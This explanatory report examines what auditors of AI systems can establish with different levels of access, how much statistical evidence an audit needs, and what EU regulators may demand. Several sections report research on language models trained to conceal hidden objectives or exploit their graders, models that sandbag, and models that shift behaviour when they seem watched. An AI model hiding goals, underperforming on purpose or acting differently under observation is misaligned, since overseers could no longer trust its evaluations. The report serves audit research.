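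A company can withdraw a voluntary promise, just as Twitter and Meta withdrew their research tools. A law could make the protection more durable. The Platform Accountability and Transparency Act, proposed in the US Senate in 2021, would have shielded journalists and researchers who scrape public data, use donated data or create research accounts, if they took reasonable steps to protect privacy.

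A similar law for hiring tools would let researchers submit invented applicants without risking a lawsuit. Employers could reasonably object that their recruiters would waste time on people who don't exist, and that a convincing invented applicant might take a real one's place on a shortlist. Researchers could avoid most of this harm by testing the tool on a vacancy they had invented, as Wall and Schellmann did, but the developer would have to sell or lend them an employer's account.

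## What can a checker establish with each kind of access?

A researcher who borrows an employer's account can submit recordings to the hiring tool and see the scores. This is black-box access, the shallowest level that Casper and colleagues distinguish. Deeper access allows more kinds of tests, but companies are reluctant to give it, and researchers disagree about how often a checker needs it.

### Black-box access: inputs and outputs

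In the hiring case, an auditor with black-box access could compare the tool's scores for the same answers given in different accents, or for the same recording with and without background noise. A program can also try thousands of small variations on an input to find some that make the tool fail. Cen and Alur compare this kind of access to crash-testing a car. A black-box test doesn't depend on how the tool works inside, so an auditor can reuse it on a competitor's tool, or on the same tool after the developer rebuilds it.

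Checkers can answer some questions with even less access. In 2021, the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights investigated an algorithm that the Dutch tax administration used to look for fraud in childcare benefits. The institute could not query the algorithm or see the data behind its decisions, and had only counts of past right and wrong decisions by gender. These counts still served as evidence of indirect discrimination in legal proceedings against the government, according to *Access Denied* (Zaccour, Binns and Rocher, 2025).

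A black-box checker finds only the problems that its own inputs trigger. If the hiring tool fails when an applicant switches between two languages, an auditor whose test recordings contain no such switch will miss the fault. Test inputs also have to be complete. In simulations by Zaccour and colleagues, leaving one important piece of information out of the data could mislead the auditor about the gap between two groups.

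Casper and colleagues add that a black-box checker can't examine the parts of a system separately. If the hiring tool gives low scores to speakers with an accent, the checker can't tell from the scores alone whether the transcription or the evaluation caused them.

### Grey-box access: a partial view inside

For a language model, grey-box access often means seeing the probability the model gave to each possible next word. For the hiring tool, it could mean seeing the transcript. An auditor who reads a garbled transcript knows that the speech recognition failed.

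Probabilities also speed up the search for failures. If the tool reports only "invite" or "reject", an auditor who adds a little noise to a recording and still gets "invite" has learned almost nothing. If the auditor can see that the probability of "invite" fell from 90% to 60%, they have good reason to add more noise. They still don't know how the model arrives at its probabilities.

"Grey-box" has a second meaning, which can make audit reports hard to compare. In *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026), a grey-box investigator has the records of a system in use, such as its logs and the instructions given to the model, but not the model itself. An employer that bought the hiring tool is typically in this position. An outside regulator who arrives after an incident typically starts with black-box access and needs the developer's cooperation to get more.

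Nobody in this arrangement sees everything. The developer's staff have the deepest technical access, but *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026) notes that users and outside researchers often observe behaviour that doesn't appear in controlled tests. For example, the developer may have tested the tool only in a quiet room and so not seen how it handles background noise.

### White-box access, with or without a copy of the model

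De facto white-box access lets a checker run any test on a model's internals while the model stays on the developer's servers. With full white-box access, the checker can also copy the model. Casper and colleagues list no test that requires a copy, so a checker loses little by working remotely if the developer's interface is flexible enough. In 2024, they called the design of such interfaces an open area of research.

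A checker who can use a model's internals can search for inputs that cause failures instead of guessing them. The model's gradients show how its output would respond to a small change in any part of the input, and a program can follow them step by step towards an input that makes the model fail. With language models, the input it finds often looks like nonsense that a human tester would be very unlikely to try.

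The checker can also study activations, the intermediate values a model computes while producing an output. Casper and colleagues give the example of an auditor who wants to know whether a chatbot tells conservatives and liberals what they want to hear. Sample conversations can reveal this behavior but can't rule it out. The auditor could instead train a simple classifier to predict the user's politics from the chatbot's activations. If the classifier fails, the auditor has much stronger evidence that the chatbot isn't adapting its answers to the user's politics.

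An auditor could use the same method to check whether the hiring tool's scoring model picks up an applicant's first language. A positive result would be harder to interpret, because a model can hold information that doesn't affect the score.

White-box access also lets a checker fine-tune a model, which means training it a little further on new examples. Fine-tuning can bring back abilities that the developer tried to remove. This matters more for general-purpose models, which may have learned dangerous things from the internet, than for a tool that scores interviews.

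Even a checker with the whole model can't tell from its weights what the developer knew, which applicants the developer left out of the training data, or whether employers are using this version of the tool.

### Outside-the-box access: files and people

An auditor with outside-the-box access to the hiring tool might learn from the training data that only 30 of the 1,000 earlier applicants spoke English as a second language. An internal report might show that the developer had measured transcription errors by accent and launched the tool anyway. Internal test results also save the auditor work by showing what the developer has already tested.

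Cen and Alur describe a problem at Facebook that such access might have exposed sooner. Around 2017, Facebook gave emoji reactions five times as much weight as likes when ranking posts in its news feed. The company's data scientists found that posts that drew the angry emoji were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation. Facebook did not detect the problem until 2019, and the public learned of it from a whistleblower in 2021. An auditor who had seen the weights could have asked the company to justify them.

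In Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, Maurice Chiodo argues that auditors "need access to people, primarily." Chiodo is a mathematician at the University of Cambridge who says he has audited around 30 AI companies. He thinks an auditor with a million documents gets no more done than one with none. An engineer can explain in a minute which of 400 test reports led to a change in the product. Chiodo also thinks an audit team needs an expert for every role on the development team, because otherwise nobody can check that role's work.

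An auditor needs to interview staff to find out how they made a decision, including what they knew and intended. Staff may misremember events or protect their employer, so the auditor also needs documents to check what they say. An auditor who only wants to know whether two groups get different scores doesn't need interviews.

### Matching the question to the access

The table shows the least access that could answer four questions about the hiring tool.

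| Question | Least access that can answer it | What the answer leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Do results differ between groups? | Counts of past results for each group, or black-box access if the records are poor | Why they differ |
| Why did one applicant score 41? | Grey-box access to the transcript, if the transcription went wrong; white-box access if the fault lies in the scoring | Why the recruiter accepted the score |
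| Does the tool have a flaw that ordinary tests miss? | Black-box access, if the auditor happens to try the right input; white-box access for a more systematic search | Whether it has other flaws |
| Did the developer know about a problem, or intend it? | Outside-the-box access to internal documents and staff | What nobody wrote down or will admit |

The reason for a single score is hard to establish. A black-box checker can change one part of an interview at a time and see how the score moves. The EU's Court of Justice suggested that Dun & Bradstreet might give CK similar information about her credit rating. However, Casper and colleagues warn that such methods often fail to identify what caused an output. Asking a language model to explain itself doesn't solve this problem, because its explanations tend not to match how it reached its answer.

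### Is black-box access enough?

Casper and colleagues argue that black-box access is insufficient for a rigorous audit. Cen and Alur think every auditor should have at least this access, and that it is sufficient for some audits. Their main argument is that the same training data, code or design can produce many different models, which is known as model multiplicity.

Suppose the developer trains the hiring tool twice on the same past applicants, starting from different random weights. It then tries both versions on 1,000 new applicants, 200 of whom are non-native speakers. Both versions are right 90% of the time, but they make their mistakes on different people:

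| | Wrong about non-native speakers | Wrong about native speakers | Wrong overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version A | 20 of 200 (10%) | 80 of 800 (10%) | 100 of 1,000 |
| Version B | 60 of 200 (30%) | 40 of 800 (5%) | 100 of 1,000 |

An auditor who has only the training data and the code can't tell which version of the model the developer sold. An auditor who also had every setting, including the random starting weights, might be able to rebuild the model, but testing the finished model would be much easier. Cen and Alur therefore rank access to the finished model above access to its data, its training procedure or its "skeleton", meaning the design without the weights.

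Multiplicity may matter less for group averages than this example suggests. Zaccour and colleagues simulated audits of two models, one predicting reoffending and one predicting health insurance coverage. In one version, the auditor could not see the model's outputs but knew its type and configuration. The auditor trained a copy on similar data and measured the gap between racial groups in the copy's predictions. With equally large test samples, these estimates were about as reliable as estimates from the real model's outputs. A copy would be much less useful to a rejected applicant, because two models with the same averages can disagree about one person.

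Casper and colleagues want auditors to have data and code as well as the model, and multiplicity is not an argument against this. Like Cen and Alur, they hold that querying a system can't reveal its developer's intentions. Cen and Alur also accept that auditors often need additional information, while Casper and colleagues concede that even the deepest access doesn't guarantee a good audit.

Cen and Alur differ from Casper and colleagues partly because they have different audits in mind. Cen and Alur start with a requirement that someone has already defined, such as a limit on the gap between two groups' selection rates, which New York's bias audits compare. They see no clear need for more than black-box access to check such a requirement if the auditor has a suitable set of applicants to test. Casper and colleagues have in mind an open-ended search for anything that might go wrong, including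 very rare failures, which no finite number of queries can rule out.

Cen and Alur want a standard test that auditors can run cheaply and repeatedly on many systems, which is hard if every audit requires experts to study a different model's internals. Casper and colleagues fear that a weak audit will make the public trust a system that doesn't deserve it, and that black-box audits will become the norm because companies prefer them. In 2021, Google told EU legislators that there would always be better ways to verify an AI system's performance than direct access to its source code, such as input/output auditing.

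### Can the checker trust the answers?

The results of a black-box audit may not match how a system behaves in practice. A developer could connect the auditor to a cleaned-up version of its tool, or correct the outputs for test cases it recognises. Cen and Alur's claim that the results are "guaranteed to be faithful" to the system's behaviour in practice is therefore too strong, and they list manipulation by developers as a problem for future work.

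Goyal and colleagues tested how much access an auditor needs to notice such cheating. They trained 1,500 small models that each gave a yes-or-no answer. For some queries, a simulated developer reported the model's answer to a different input, chosen to look plausible. Another neural network served as the auditor and rated how suspicious each answer was. The researchers measured how often it rated a false answer as more suspicious than an honest one, where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

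The auditor scored about 0.5 when it saw only the model's yes-or-no answers, however many queries it made. Seeing the model's raw score raised this by 0.08 on average, and seeing all its hidden layers raised it by roughly another 0.11, but even then the auditor missed a lot on average.

The results were very different when the auditor had to estimate the gap between two groups and the developer was honest. If the network playing the auditor was large enough, more queries cut its average error by 0.04 to 0.10, on a scale where the largest possible gap is 1. Access to the model's internals cut the error by only 0.01 to 0.03. This makes sense because the gap is a difference between average outputs, and the auditor can already see the outputs.

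These models were tiny, with five inputs each, so the exact figures won't carry over to a commercial hiring tool. But the results suggest how to settle much of the argument between the two 2024 papers. An auditor comparing groups should ask for more data before asking for the model's weights, unless the developer has a reason to cheat. In that case, a black-box auditor could also submit the same recordings through an ordinary employer's account, without telling the developer, and compare the scores.

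A general-purpose model's answers can mislead an auditor even if the developer is honest. In August 2026, researchers at Transluce, a non-profit AI lab, reported that leading models change their behaviour depending on who they appear to be talking to. The effects were small on average, but Krywko reports that the models tended to answer more cautiously when the user seemed to work for an AI lab. Auditors who say who they are might therefore see slightly better behaviour than the public does.

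### Searching for planted behaviour

Researchers can compare kinds of access directly by hiding a flaw in a model and asking people who don't know about it to investigate. Samuel Marks, Johannes Treutlein and colleagues did this in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). They trained a language model to exploit weaknesses in the system that graded its answers, and to conceal this. Three of four teams discovered the objective. According to Goyal and colleagues, the team that failed could only query the model, while a team that succeeded had its weights and training data.

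This only weakly supports the case for deeper access, because it involved one model and only one team had to rely on queries. The successful team had both weights and training data, so the comparison also doesn't show which mattered.

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger comparison, with an AI agent in place of human teams. They made 56 versions of an open language model, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as inventing citations or favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, and trained them not to confess. The agent could chat with each model and in most set-ups had one other tool. It then made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour and succeeded if any was right.

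With chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The best additional tool raised this to 58.0% without access to the model's internals. With this tool, a helper model wrote the beginnings of many texts, and the model under investigation continued them outside the usual conversation format.

White-box tools did less well. On models that had learned their behaviour from written descriptions and had the weaker training against confessing, these tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models with stronger training against confessing, the agent did slightly worse with white-box tools than with chat alone. With one tool, which altered a model's activations to make it more honest, success fell to 22.3%. The altered models often confessed to faults they didn't have, and the agent wasted time on these false confessions.

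Some flaws appeared only when the agent prompted the models in an unusual way. One set of models only praised researchers from Anthropic, an AI developer, but treated everyone else normally. The agent rarely discovered this by chatting with the models, and no white-box tool helped. It found the flaw in 29 of 32 runs on two of these models when it had a tool that made them write the user's messages as well as their own. The models invented users who said they worked at Anthropic, so the agent knew what to test.

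These results suggest that white-box access doesn't automatically help an auditor find more, but they don't show that a model's internals hold nothing useful. In one case, a white-box tool identified features connected with competitive programming, which was directly relevant to the hidden behaviour, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles. A better investigator might have followed the clue. Sheshadri and colleagues also planted each behaviour deliberately with narrow training, which may make it easier to find than a flaw that develops by accident.

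The results also show that black-box access can vary a lot. The most successful tools controlled the format of the conversation or the first words of the model's reply, which an ordinary chat window doesn't allow. An auditor negotiating for black-box access should ask for these options.

Reading a model's internals can also give an auditor false confidence. Goyal and colleagues trained lie detectors on four open language models. A detector with access to one hidden layer and 100 example conversations scored slightly higher (0.92 on a scale from 0.5 to 1) than one with 3,000 conversations but no access to hidden layers (0.90). With full access and the most data, the average score was 0.99, but it fell to 0.67 for kinds of lie that were not in the training examples. An auditor rarely knows in advance what kind of lie to look for. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues,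 2025) found that testers could not reliably distinguish models that hid their abilities from harmless ones.

### How much does an audit take on the company's word?

Because access affects what an audit can find, readers of an audit report need to know what the auditor was allowed to see and do. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels for audits of the companies that build the most advanced general-purpose models. At higher levels, the auditor relies less on what the company says.

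| Level | Typical access | What the auditor still has to assume | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: limited | A few weeks to a few months; queries to several versions of a model; some internal information; interviews with key staff | The company's statements are largely true | $300,000–600,000 |
| 2: moderate | At least several months; grey-box access; internal documents; interviews across departments | The samples are representative, and the company isn't actively deceiving the auditor | $1 million or more |
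| 3: high | Several years; white-box access to all models; authority to examine anything | The monitoring works, and at least one auditor is honest and competent | Several million dollars a year |
| 4: very high | Continuous checks, including of hardware; several independent teams; inspections at short notice | The company has no method of evasion that the designers of the checks don't know about | Several million dollars a year |

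A level 1 auditor might conclude that three weeks of testing produced no evidence that a model can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. The auditor would still know little about what the company does with its other models, or whether staff follow the written safety policy. A level 2 auditor could repeat some of the company's own tests and confirm that staff followed the release procedure for one model. The auditor would also check that the model being examined is the one customers use.

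In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues described level 1 as the peak of current practice and level 4 as not feasible. They recommended level 1 as a minimum for advanced AI in general and level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. The outside investigation of the Hugging Face break-in was too short and had too little access to the main model to meet level 1.

Lack of time can undermine an audit even when access is otherwise good. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) treats time as a separate part of access, alongside the model and information about it. It reports that two outside testers, Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute, had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. Testers with more time can design tests for the particular model, fix those that don't work and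 repeat those with surprising results.

An auditor who calculates a hiring tool's selection rates from the employer's spreadsheet has to trust that the spreadsheet is complete and that its scores came from the tool now in use. With access to the tool's logs, the auditor can draw a sample directly and check whether the employer left anyone out. Resubmitting a few of the recordings the tool has already scored would show whether the live version still gives the same scores.

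## How much evidence does an audit need, and who has to prove what?

Suppose the hiring tool selected 30% of the men who applied and 21% of the women. The women's impact ratio, their selection rate divided by that of the group with the highest rate, is 0.70, which is below the common minimum of 0.80. The tool may favour men, or the men in this batch may happen to have given better answers. An auditor needs enough applicants to tell which, and somebody has to decide what happens if there are too few.

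### An audit as a hypothesis test

Cen and Alur treat an audit as a hypothesis test, the standard statistical method for choosing between two claims on incomplete evidence. They write *f* for the system and *g*(*f*) for the amount by which it exceeds a requirement, so the system complies if *g*(*f*) ≤ 0. If the law allows a gap of 6 percentage points between men's and women's selection rates, *g*(*f*) is the size of the gap minus 6. A gap of 9 points gives 3, a breach, and a gap of 1 point gives −5, which complies. Other requirements fit the same form. For example, *g*(*f*) could be the largest difference in score between two recordings of the same answers, minus the difference the law allows.

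The auditor can't calculate *g*(*f*) exactly, because it depends on everyone the tool might score and the auditor sees only some of them. The auditor needs evidence, such as past results or the scores of test recordings, and a decision rule that turns the evidence into a verdict. The auditor must also choose how often the rule may wrongly fail a compliant tool (5% is a common choice) and make assumptions about the evidence, for instance that the applicants in the logs resemble those who usually apply.

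### The same tool with 100 and 400 applicants per group

Assume first that the law allows no gap at all, and that the auditor presumes the tool complies. The auditor calculates *z*, the observed gap divided by its standard error, which measures how much the gap typically varies by chance. For two groups of *n* applicants each:

*z* = (*p*₁ − *p*₂) / √(2*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*)

Here *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two selection rates, and *p* is the combined rate, 25.5%. With 100 men and 100 women, the standard error is 6.16 points, so *z* is 9 / 6.16, or about 1.46. This is below the usual threshold of 1.96, which a compliant tool would exceed in one direction or the other 5% of the time, so the auditor can't declare a breach. With 400 men and 400 women, if the selection rates stay the same, the standard error halves and *z* doubles to about 2.92, so the auditor can declare a breach.

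An auditor with less data is less likely to detect a real gap in selection rates, so a company that knows this has a reason to hand over as little data as possible. If a tool selects 30% of one group and 21% of another in the long run, an auditor with data on 400 applicants per group has about an 83% chance of finding a statistically significant gap. With 100 per group, the chance is about 31%.

Cen and Alur see this incentive in New York City's hiring law, which asks for "statistically significant" audits without specifying what the auditor should presume. They add that an auditor who presumes compliance can find significant evidence against it, but never for it. Under that presumption, even a company with a perfectly fair tool could not meet a requirement to show significant evidence of compliance, however much data it supplied.

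### Putting the burden on the company

The auditor can instead presume that the tool does not comply. The company then has to prove otherwise, so it gains from handing over more data. The 5% limit now applies to the risk of clearing a tool that breaks the law, instead of the risk of condemning a compliant one.

The law has to allow some gap under this approach, because no amount of data can show that a gap is exactly zero. Suppose the limit is 6 points, which is the same as an impact ratio of 0.80 when the higher selection rate is 30%. A second tool selects 30% of men and 29% of women. Its observed gap is 5 points below the limit, so *z* is now 5 divided by the standard error. With 100 applicants per group, *z* is about 0.78. This is less than 1.645, the threshold for a test in one direction, and the tool fails. With 1,000 per group, *z* is about 2.45 and the tool passes. (The company must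 also show that the tool doesn't favour women by 6 points or more, which is easier with these figures.)

*Fairness Testing for Algorithmic Pricing* (Huang and Hooker, 2026) recommends this approach, which drug regulators use to check that two products are equivalent. In the paper's scheme, a tool passes if the whole plausible range for its gap lies within the limits and fails if the whole range lies outside them. Any other result, including the one with 100 applicants, is "insufficient information" rather than a failure. It doesn't count as a pass either, and the auditor should collect more data. The table applies both approaches to the two tools.

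| Men and women selected | Applicants per group | Plausible gap in points (90% interval) | Auditor presumes there is no gap | Company must show a gap under 6 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30%, 21% | 100 | −1.1 to 19.1 | No breach found | Insufficient information |
| 30%, 21% | 400 | 4.0 to 14.0 | Breach | Insufficient information |
| 30%, 21% | 2,000 | 6.7 to 11.3 | Breach | Fail |
| 30%, 29% | 100 | −9.6 to 11.6 | No breach found | Insufficient information |
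| 30%, 29% | 1,000 | −2.4 to 4.4 | No breach found | Pass |
| 30%, 29% | 20,000 | 0.2 to 1.8 | Breach | Pass |

With 400 applicants per group, the auditor can be confident that the first tool has a gap, but not that the gap exceeds 6 points. With 20,000 per group, an auditor who presumes there is no gap would fail the second tool over a one-point difference. A "significant" result therefore means little unless the auditor states which limit the test used.

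Huang and Hooker think the company should bear the burden of proof because it controls the system. This argument is strong for a large developer with millions of records, but a small employer would find the burden harder to meet. With 100 applicants per group, a tool that selected 30% of both men and women still could not pass, because the margin of error on the difference is more than 10 points. Even with 1,000 per group, a tool with a true gap of one point would pass only about three times in four.

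Several small employers could pool their records, although the audit would then provide less information about how any one of them uses the tool. An auditor with black-box access could also add test recordings, if these resemble real interviews closely enough.

Reversing the burden of proof rewards a company for supplying more data, whether or not the data is representative. An employer might hand over records for 1,000 applicants per group from the months when its results looked best. The auditor should therefore choose the sample, or at least the period it covers.

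### How limits and assumptions change the verdict

Huang and Hooker tried their method on quotes from 34 car insurers in Illinois, which ProPublica had collected for a single driver profile. The insurers charged $34 to $158 a year more in zip codes where at least half the residents were not white than in other zip codes of comparable risk. An insurer passed if it met a price ratio limit based on the 0.80 rule and the gap was no more than 5% of the average premium, or $18.51.

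All 34 failed, but some only because of the second limit. Garrison, for example, charged about $34, or 9%, more, well within the first limit. The data can't show that any insurer discriminates against individuals, because they compare neighbourhoods and account for only two other factors, a state measure of risk and whether the zip code was in Chicago.

A statistical assumption mattered even more in a second test, which examined whether the insurers' use of local risk partly stood in for race. Huang and Hooker estimated how strongly risk affected prices, first without and then with information about each zip code's racial make-up. A large change suggests that risk is a proxy for race. The usual formula treats the two estimates as independent, even though both come from the same prices. Huang and Hooker would have flagged none of the insurers with that formula, but they flagged 16 when they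 allowed for the overlap.

### Gaps close to the limit

An auditor who pays for each query does not have to decide in advance how many to make. *Sequential Fairness Auditing with Limited Output Access* (Pitsiorlas, Sourla and Kountouris, 2026) simulates an auditor who reviews the evidence after every answer. The auditor stops once the evidence is strong enough to conclude that a model is within the fairness limit or over it, and makes at most 4,000 queries. The models used US census data to predict whether someone earned more than $50,000. The limit was a gap of 5 percentage points between the shares of men and women whom a model labelled high earners.

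Two models had gaps of about 17 points, and the auditor needed around 200 queries on average to find each breach. For two others, with gaps of about 9 points, the average was around 2,400, and between a quarter and a third of the audits ended without a verdict.

Grey-box access, which let the auditor see the raw number behind each yes-or-no answer, sometimes reduced the number of queries needed. For one of the 9-point models, the average fell from 2,349 queries to 708. However, the grey-box audit measured something slightly different, because it compared average raw numbers instead of decisions.

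Richer outputs gave no consistent benefit when Pitsiorlas and colleagues used another measure of fairness, which compares only men and women who actually earned more than $50,000. Two models had gaps of about 8 points on this measure. With yes-or-no answers alone, 70–80% of the audits were inconclusive, partly because fewer people qualified for the comparison.

The presumption therefore matters most for tools near the limit. A tool with a very large gap will usually fail either way. If an audit of a borderline tool is inconclusive, the tool stays in use where the law presumes compliance, but may have to come off the market where it doesn't.

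Repeated testing can also distort the result, a problem Cen and Alur leave for future work. An auditor who makes ten independent comparisons, each with a 5% risk of a false alarm, has a 40% chance of at least one false alarm about a fully compliant tool. When the company bears the burden of proof, the risk shifts to applicants. A company whose tool is exactly at the limit could commission ten audits, with up to a 40% chance of passing at least one, and publish only the one it passed. Huang and Hooker want auditors to set the tests and limits before they look at the data. Requiring companies to publish every audit they commission would also help.

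### Checking for altered answers

All these calculations assume that the system treats the auditor as it treats everyone else. If it doesn't, collecting more answers won't help. *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (Garcia Bourrée, Godinot and colleagues, 2025) mentions a joint study of political polarisation by Meta and independent scientists. Critics later found that Facebook's recommendation algorithm had behaved differently during the study than before it.

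An auditor can check for this by including some queries for which they already know the system's normal answer. In the hiring case, these could be recordings that the auditor has already submitted through an ordinary employer's account. Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues (2026), in *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers*, give the probability that such checks reveal altered answers:

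1 − (1 − *q* × *m* / *n*)^*k*

- *n* is the number of queries in the audit.
- *m* is the number of those queries to which the company gives altered answers.
- *k* is the number of verification queries, for which the auditor knows the normal answer.
- *q* is the probability that the company can't distinguish a verification query from the others.

Each verification query has a probability of *q* × *m* / *n* of exposing an altered answer, so the probability that none of *k* queries exposes one is (1 − *q* × *m* / *n*)ᵏ.

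Suppose the company alters 5% of its answers and can't recognise any verification query, so *q* is 1. An auditor who checks 20 answers will detect the alterations 64% of the time, and one who checks 60 will detect them 95% of the time. If the company recognises half of the verification queries, 60 checks detect the alterations only 78% of the time. If it recognises none but alters only 1% of its answers, the auditor needs about 300 checks for a 95% chance of detecting them.

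A mismatch doesn't prove that anyone intended to deceive the auditor, because the developer may have updated the tool between the two submissions. The auditor should therefore make the submissions close together and ask for a record of changes.

These checks work better if a company has to alter more answers to pass. Godinot and colleagues propose making it answer a much larger set of queries, while a cryptographic method hides which answers the auditor reads. They calculated how this would change the chance of catching a company that tried to hide half of its gap from an auditor with 50 verification queries. The chance rose from 68% to 90% for a racial gap in a model trained on the COMPAS data, but only from 1.5% to 2.8% for a model trained on Twitter posts, where the smaller group made up 8% of the data. The Twitter model's gap was small to begin with, and a few altered answers have a large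 effect on a small group's average.

### Using what the auditor already knows

Garcia Bourrée and colleagues studied auditors who don't know how a system normally answers but collect their own examples with known correct answers. These auditors become suspicious if the system makes more mistakes on the examples than a good model should.

The auditor has to keep the examples secret. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues proved that a company that knows what the auditor expects can always find answers that look both fair and honest. Even with secret examples, the auditor can miss manipulation when the correct answers show no gap between groups, because a company that removes a gap from its answers also brings them closer to the correct ones.

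In experiments with census data and photographs of celebrities, a company could hide gaps of 10 to 20 points, depending on the task and the model. When the task was to judge whether someone in a photograph was smiling, the gap it could hide shrank towards zero as the auditor made more queries. In the other tasks, the company could still hide part of its gap from an auditor who made 5,000 queries. Extra mistakes are easier to notice when the task is judging smiles because good models make few mistakes on it, whereas they make many when they predict something like employment.

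For the hiring tool, this method should therefore work better on transcripts than on scores, just as planted errors do in a test of recruiters.

### Models that respond to who is asking

*User awareness in frontier models*, an August 2026 Transluce study by Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues, examined how models adapt to the user by presenting Anthropic's Claude with 280 user identities. A quarter were well-known people in AI, a quarter were invented people with the same employers, and the rest were celebrities and ordinary Americans. The tasks had nothing to do with who the user was.

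Claude put its chance of solving hard problems 1.5 percentage points lower on average with the well-known AI figures than with ordinary Americans, and it graded answers 0.11 points lower on a ten-point scale. The invented employees produced smaller shifts in the same direction, so an auditor's employer might affect the results even if the model has never encountered the auditor's name.

Claude's stated confidence that it would act as it had said fell by an average of 1.4 points when the user was identified as a well-known AI figure, but by 5.0 points when the user was identified as Amanda Askell, who leads the training of Claude's character at Anthropic. Zhong and colleagues then tested Askell's identity on 24 models from six families. Of these, 22 expressed less confidence with Askell than with ordinary users, and the drop was statistically significant for 16.

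None of these tasks involved hiring. If a model became slightly harsher towards every applicant because an auditor was asking, the gap between men and women might not change. The shift would matter more in a test of absolute behaviour, such as how often the model helps with a harmful request.

Auditors can't rely on a model's written reasoning to reveal such shifts. In the Askell tests, the user's identity appeared in 64% of the reasoning records from GLM-4.6, an older model. The figure was less than 3% for the latest Claude and GPT models, but 63% for Gemini 3.5 Flash.

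Chiodo, the mathematician who audits AI companies, told Krywko that auditors need to "sample the model when it doesn't think that you're looking." Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, objected that randomly sampling a model's conversations doesn't help people anticipate new problems. An auditor could sample ordinary conversations to check whether test results hold in normal use, and also design tests for failures that have not yet occurred.

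## What can regulators and certification bodies demand to see?

An auditor without legal powers can examine only what a company agrees to show or what anyone could find by using its product. A regulator can order the company to hand over more, and a certification body can refuse a certificate that some products need before they go on sale. Under the EU's AI Act, both have a right to the documents and training data they need, but they must try other means before they look inside a system.

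### Who needs an outside certificate

Before selling a high-risk system, a developer must complete a "conformity assessment" to show that it meets the Act's requirements. Annex III lists eight areas of sensitive use, and in seven of them the developer assesses its own system without an outside body, according to the European Commission's *Article 43* page. These seven include hiring, education, credit, welfare benefits, policing and migration, so the developer of the interview-scoring tool would do its own assessment.

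The eighth area is biometrics, which includes software that recognises faces in a crowd. A developer may assess its own biometric software only if it has fully applied official technical standards, or "common specifications" that the Commission can issue in their place. Otherwise a certification body must assess it. If police, immigration or asylum authorities will use the system, the certification body is the market surveillance authority, a national regulator that checks products on sale.

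AI in products such as medical devices goes through the assessment procedure for that product. The Digital Omnibus clarified that adding AI does not by itself oblige a manufacturer to use a certification body (amended text published by the Future of Life Institute). But a manufacturer that chooses to assess itself by following standards must also follow standards that cover all the AI requirements. Bodies that already certify these products can assess the AI in them under certain conditions, but must apply for designation under the AI Act by 28 January 2028.

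The Commission can extend outside certification to hiring and the other self-assessed areas. It must first consider how well self-assessment works and whether certification bodies have enough capacity. A shortage of certification bodies could therefore keep self-assessment in place even if it works badly.

### What a certification body may examine

The certifier of a face recognition system starts with the developer's technical documentation. According to the European Commission's *Annex VII* page, it also gets full access to the developer's training and test data where relevant to its task. It can ask for more evidence or further tests, and must run its own tests if it is not satisfied with the developer's.

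The certifier can ask for the trained model, including its parameters, only if it needs the model to assess compliance and has exhausted all other reasonable means, and it must give reasons for the request. After issuing a certificate, it audits the developer periodically, and for these audits the developer must let it into the premises where staff design and test the system. The developer must also report planned changes that could affect compliance, and the certifier decides whether they require a new assessment.

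### What a regulator can demand

Market surveillance authorities have broader powers because the AI Act builds on EU rules for ordinary products. *Regulation (EU) 2019/1020* (2019) lets them demand documents and data, enter business premises, inspect without notice and take a product off the market. They can also obtain samples under a false identity and reverse-engineer them. An authority could therefore pose as an employer and submit test recordings to the hiring tool, something a researcher might be sued for doing.

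The AI Act also gives authorities full access to the developer's documentation and data sets, where relevant and necessary. The European Commission's *Article 74* page lists two conditions for access to source code. The authority must need the code to assess whether the system meets the Act's requirements, and it must have exhausted tests and checks based on the data and documentation the developer provided, or found them insufficient. Those requirements do not apply to hiring tools until December 2027, so an authority would have little basis for demanding such a tool's code under this article before then.

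The rule is unclear about systems that learn from data. Source code shows how the developer trained and runs the hiring tool, but the scores also depend on the model's weights. Annex VII mentions trained models and their parameters, whereas Article 74 mentions only source code. An authority could argue that weights are "data" about the product, which it can demand under its general powers without trying anything else first. A developer could reply that weights are at least as sensitive as code and deserve the same protection.

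For some systems, the regulator is the AI Office, the European Commission's department for AI. The Omnibus gives it sole authority over developers that build a system on their own general-purpose model, with exceptions that include critical infrastructure and most financial services. If the hiring tool's developer also made the underlying language model, the AI Office would supervise the developer and a national authority would supervise the employer. A national authority that suspected the developer of breaking the law could ask the AI Office to investigate, but the AI Office could take four months to say whether it would, and employers might keep using the tool in the meantime.

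During an inspection, the AI Office can copy records and ask staff to explain them. This could help it find out why a developer launched a tool with a known fault, which the code and weights would not show. The Office can also order companies to preserve documents and impose daily penalties on companies that refuse to cooperate.

### Bodies that protect fundamental rights

An equality body with no role in product safety may still need to know whether a hiring tool discriminates. The European Union's AI Act originally let such bodies request documentation about Annex III systems directly. Under the amended *Article 77*, they send requests to the market surveillance authority, which must obtain the material from the developer or employer if necessary. They can now request any "information or documentation" created under the Act, not just documents about Annex III systems. They also keep any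 powers other laws give them to question companies directly.

If the documents do not settle whether someone broke the law, the equality body can ask the authority to organise tests of a high-risk system. This would help a small body with no engineers. In the Dutch childcare benefits case, the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights had only counts of past decisions for different groups of parents. With this power, a similar body could ask for a test of the algorithm itself. But the body would depend on the authority's priorities, because the article requires only that testing happen "within a reasonable time".

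### General-purpose models

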